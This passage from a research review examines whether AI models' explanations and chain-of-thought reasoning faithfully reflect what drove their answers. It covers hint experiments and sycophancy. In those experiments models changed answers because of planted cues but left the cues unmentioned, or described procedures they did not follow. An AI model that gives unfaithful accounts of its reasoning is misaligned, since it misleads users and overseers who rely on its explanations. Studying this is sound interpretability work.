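One result favours the explanations, which located the evidence more accurately than the removal test did on a set of 55 driving questions. Each scene had six camera views, and annotators had marked which view contained the evidence. Javadov and colleagues split the views into two halves. When a model's statements identified one half as decisive, that half contained the evidence 97.3% of the time. When the removal test identified one half as decisive, that half contained the evidence only 86.9% of the time.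 So models can be good at locating the evidence for an answer and bad at describing what their own answer depends on. Locating the evidence is what Hendricks and colleagues called justification, while describing what the answer depends on is introspection.

Nearly all these results come from models answering without extended reasoning. Enabling reasoning made little difference when the tests were repeated, but the repeat covered only two small open-weight models, so it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 would do with reasoning enabled.

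### Does an unmentioned hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that studies of cues set too high a standard, because a few sentences can only summarise a computation that is spread over many parts of a network. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may therefore be accurate but incomplete. They tested this on text-only models, using multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". In their main experiments with small models, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time.

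#### Asking many times

If a model leaves out the hint only to be brief, it should mention the hint on some other attempt. With the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts reached almost 90% for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With subtler hints, such as black squares marking an option, more attempts made little difference.

A user normally reads one explanation, though. If every attempt had the same probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, then

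$$1 - (1 - p)^{16} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.13$$

A model that leaves out the hint seven times out of eight could therefore still produce a figure of 90%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would have increased similarly for every type of hint. But a near-zero probability of mentioning the subtler hints would also produce the flat results they found for those hints.

#### Reasoning that carries the hint's influence

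Their stronger argument is that reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without naming the hint. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model wrote for each. With $p_h$ as the probability of the hinted answer, they measure a direct and an indirect effect:

$$\text{direct} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

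Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint (the numbers here are invented). Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but supplying the reasoning the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. In this example, the reasoning influences the answer even though it never mentions the professor.

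For the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. This is good evidence that the reasoning often affects the answer. But it doesn't show that the reasoning steps matter, because reasoning usually also names or strongly implies an answer.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues separated the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answer it names, testing Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues. The model got three right with its own misled reasoning, 30 with reasoning it had written when there were no cues, and 38 with only a suggestion of the answer it had given without cues. When the researchers edited the cue-free reasoning so that it no longer identified an answer, the model got one right. In this test, most of the improvement came from the answer named in the text. The edited versions were mostly generic,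 so more informative reasoning might have helped more.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that when reasoning omits a hint, this doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. But such reasoning, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete, doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the hint swayed the answer. Their argument also doesn't apply to explanations written after the answer, because those can't be how the hint affected the answer.

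The problem does not depend entirely on artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which frontier text models answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. However, Javadov and colleagues cite a study by Mayne and colleagues (2026) in which language models' explanations helped predict the models' behaviour on related inputs. Explanations can be informative on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular answer.

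### Shortcuts in the explanation and other causes

A trained explainer learns which sentence people usually write for an answer. General models may leave gender out of their explanations on CelebA for a similar reason, because people rarely write that they judged someone's hair colour by their gender, just as they don't cite the thickness of a box to explain a distance. This would fit the suggestion that models mention the cues that seem reasonable. But Balasubramanian and colleagues have no theory of why models mention some cues more than others, and they did not vary the models' training data.

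*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge whether an image makes a message persuasive. Without further training, models often treated the mere presence of a relevant object as proof that the image was persuasive. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model cited a coffee machine to justify calling an image persuasive, although people had rated it unpersuasive. The researchers then trained four small models on rationales written by larger models, which were given the correct label beforehand, much as human annotators are.

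For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised balanced accuracy from 61.9% to 75.1% when the model reasoned before answering. The rationales also fitted the image and the model's decision better. But Lee and colleagues report a trade-off between these gains and how strongly the model's decisions respond to changes in the visual evidence that its rationales cite. Trained explainers pose the same risk, because their rationales can improve without becoming more closely tied to what determines the answer.

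Other failures probably have different causes. When GPT-5-mini calls a mostly white apple red, it takes the shortcut in answering, and its explanation is unfaithful because it describes a more careful procedure. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the professor hint may work through sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to people's opinions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have left the marks out of its explanations because it could not identify them as an endorsement, even though they changed its answers. Rahimiakbar and colleagues did not test whether it could identify them. A model could also describe perfectly how it used the available inputs and still be unable to predict how its answer would change with a poster it hasn't seen.
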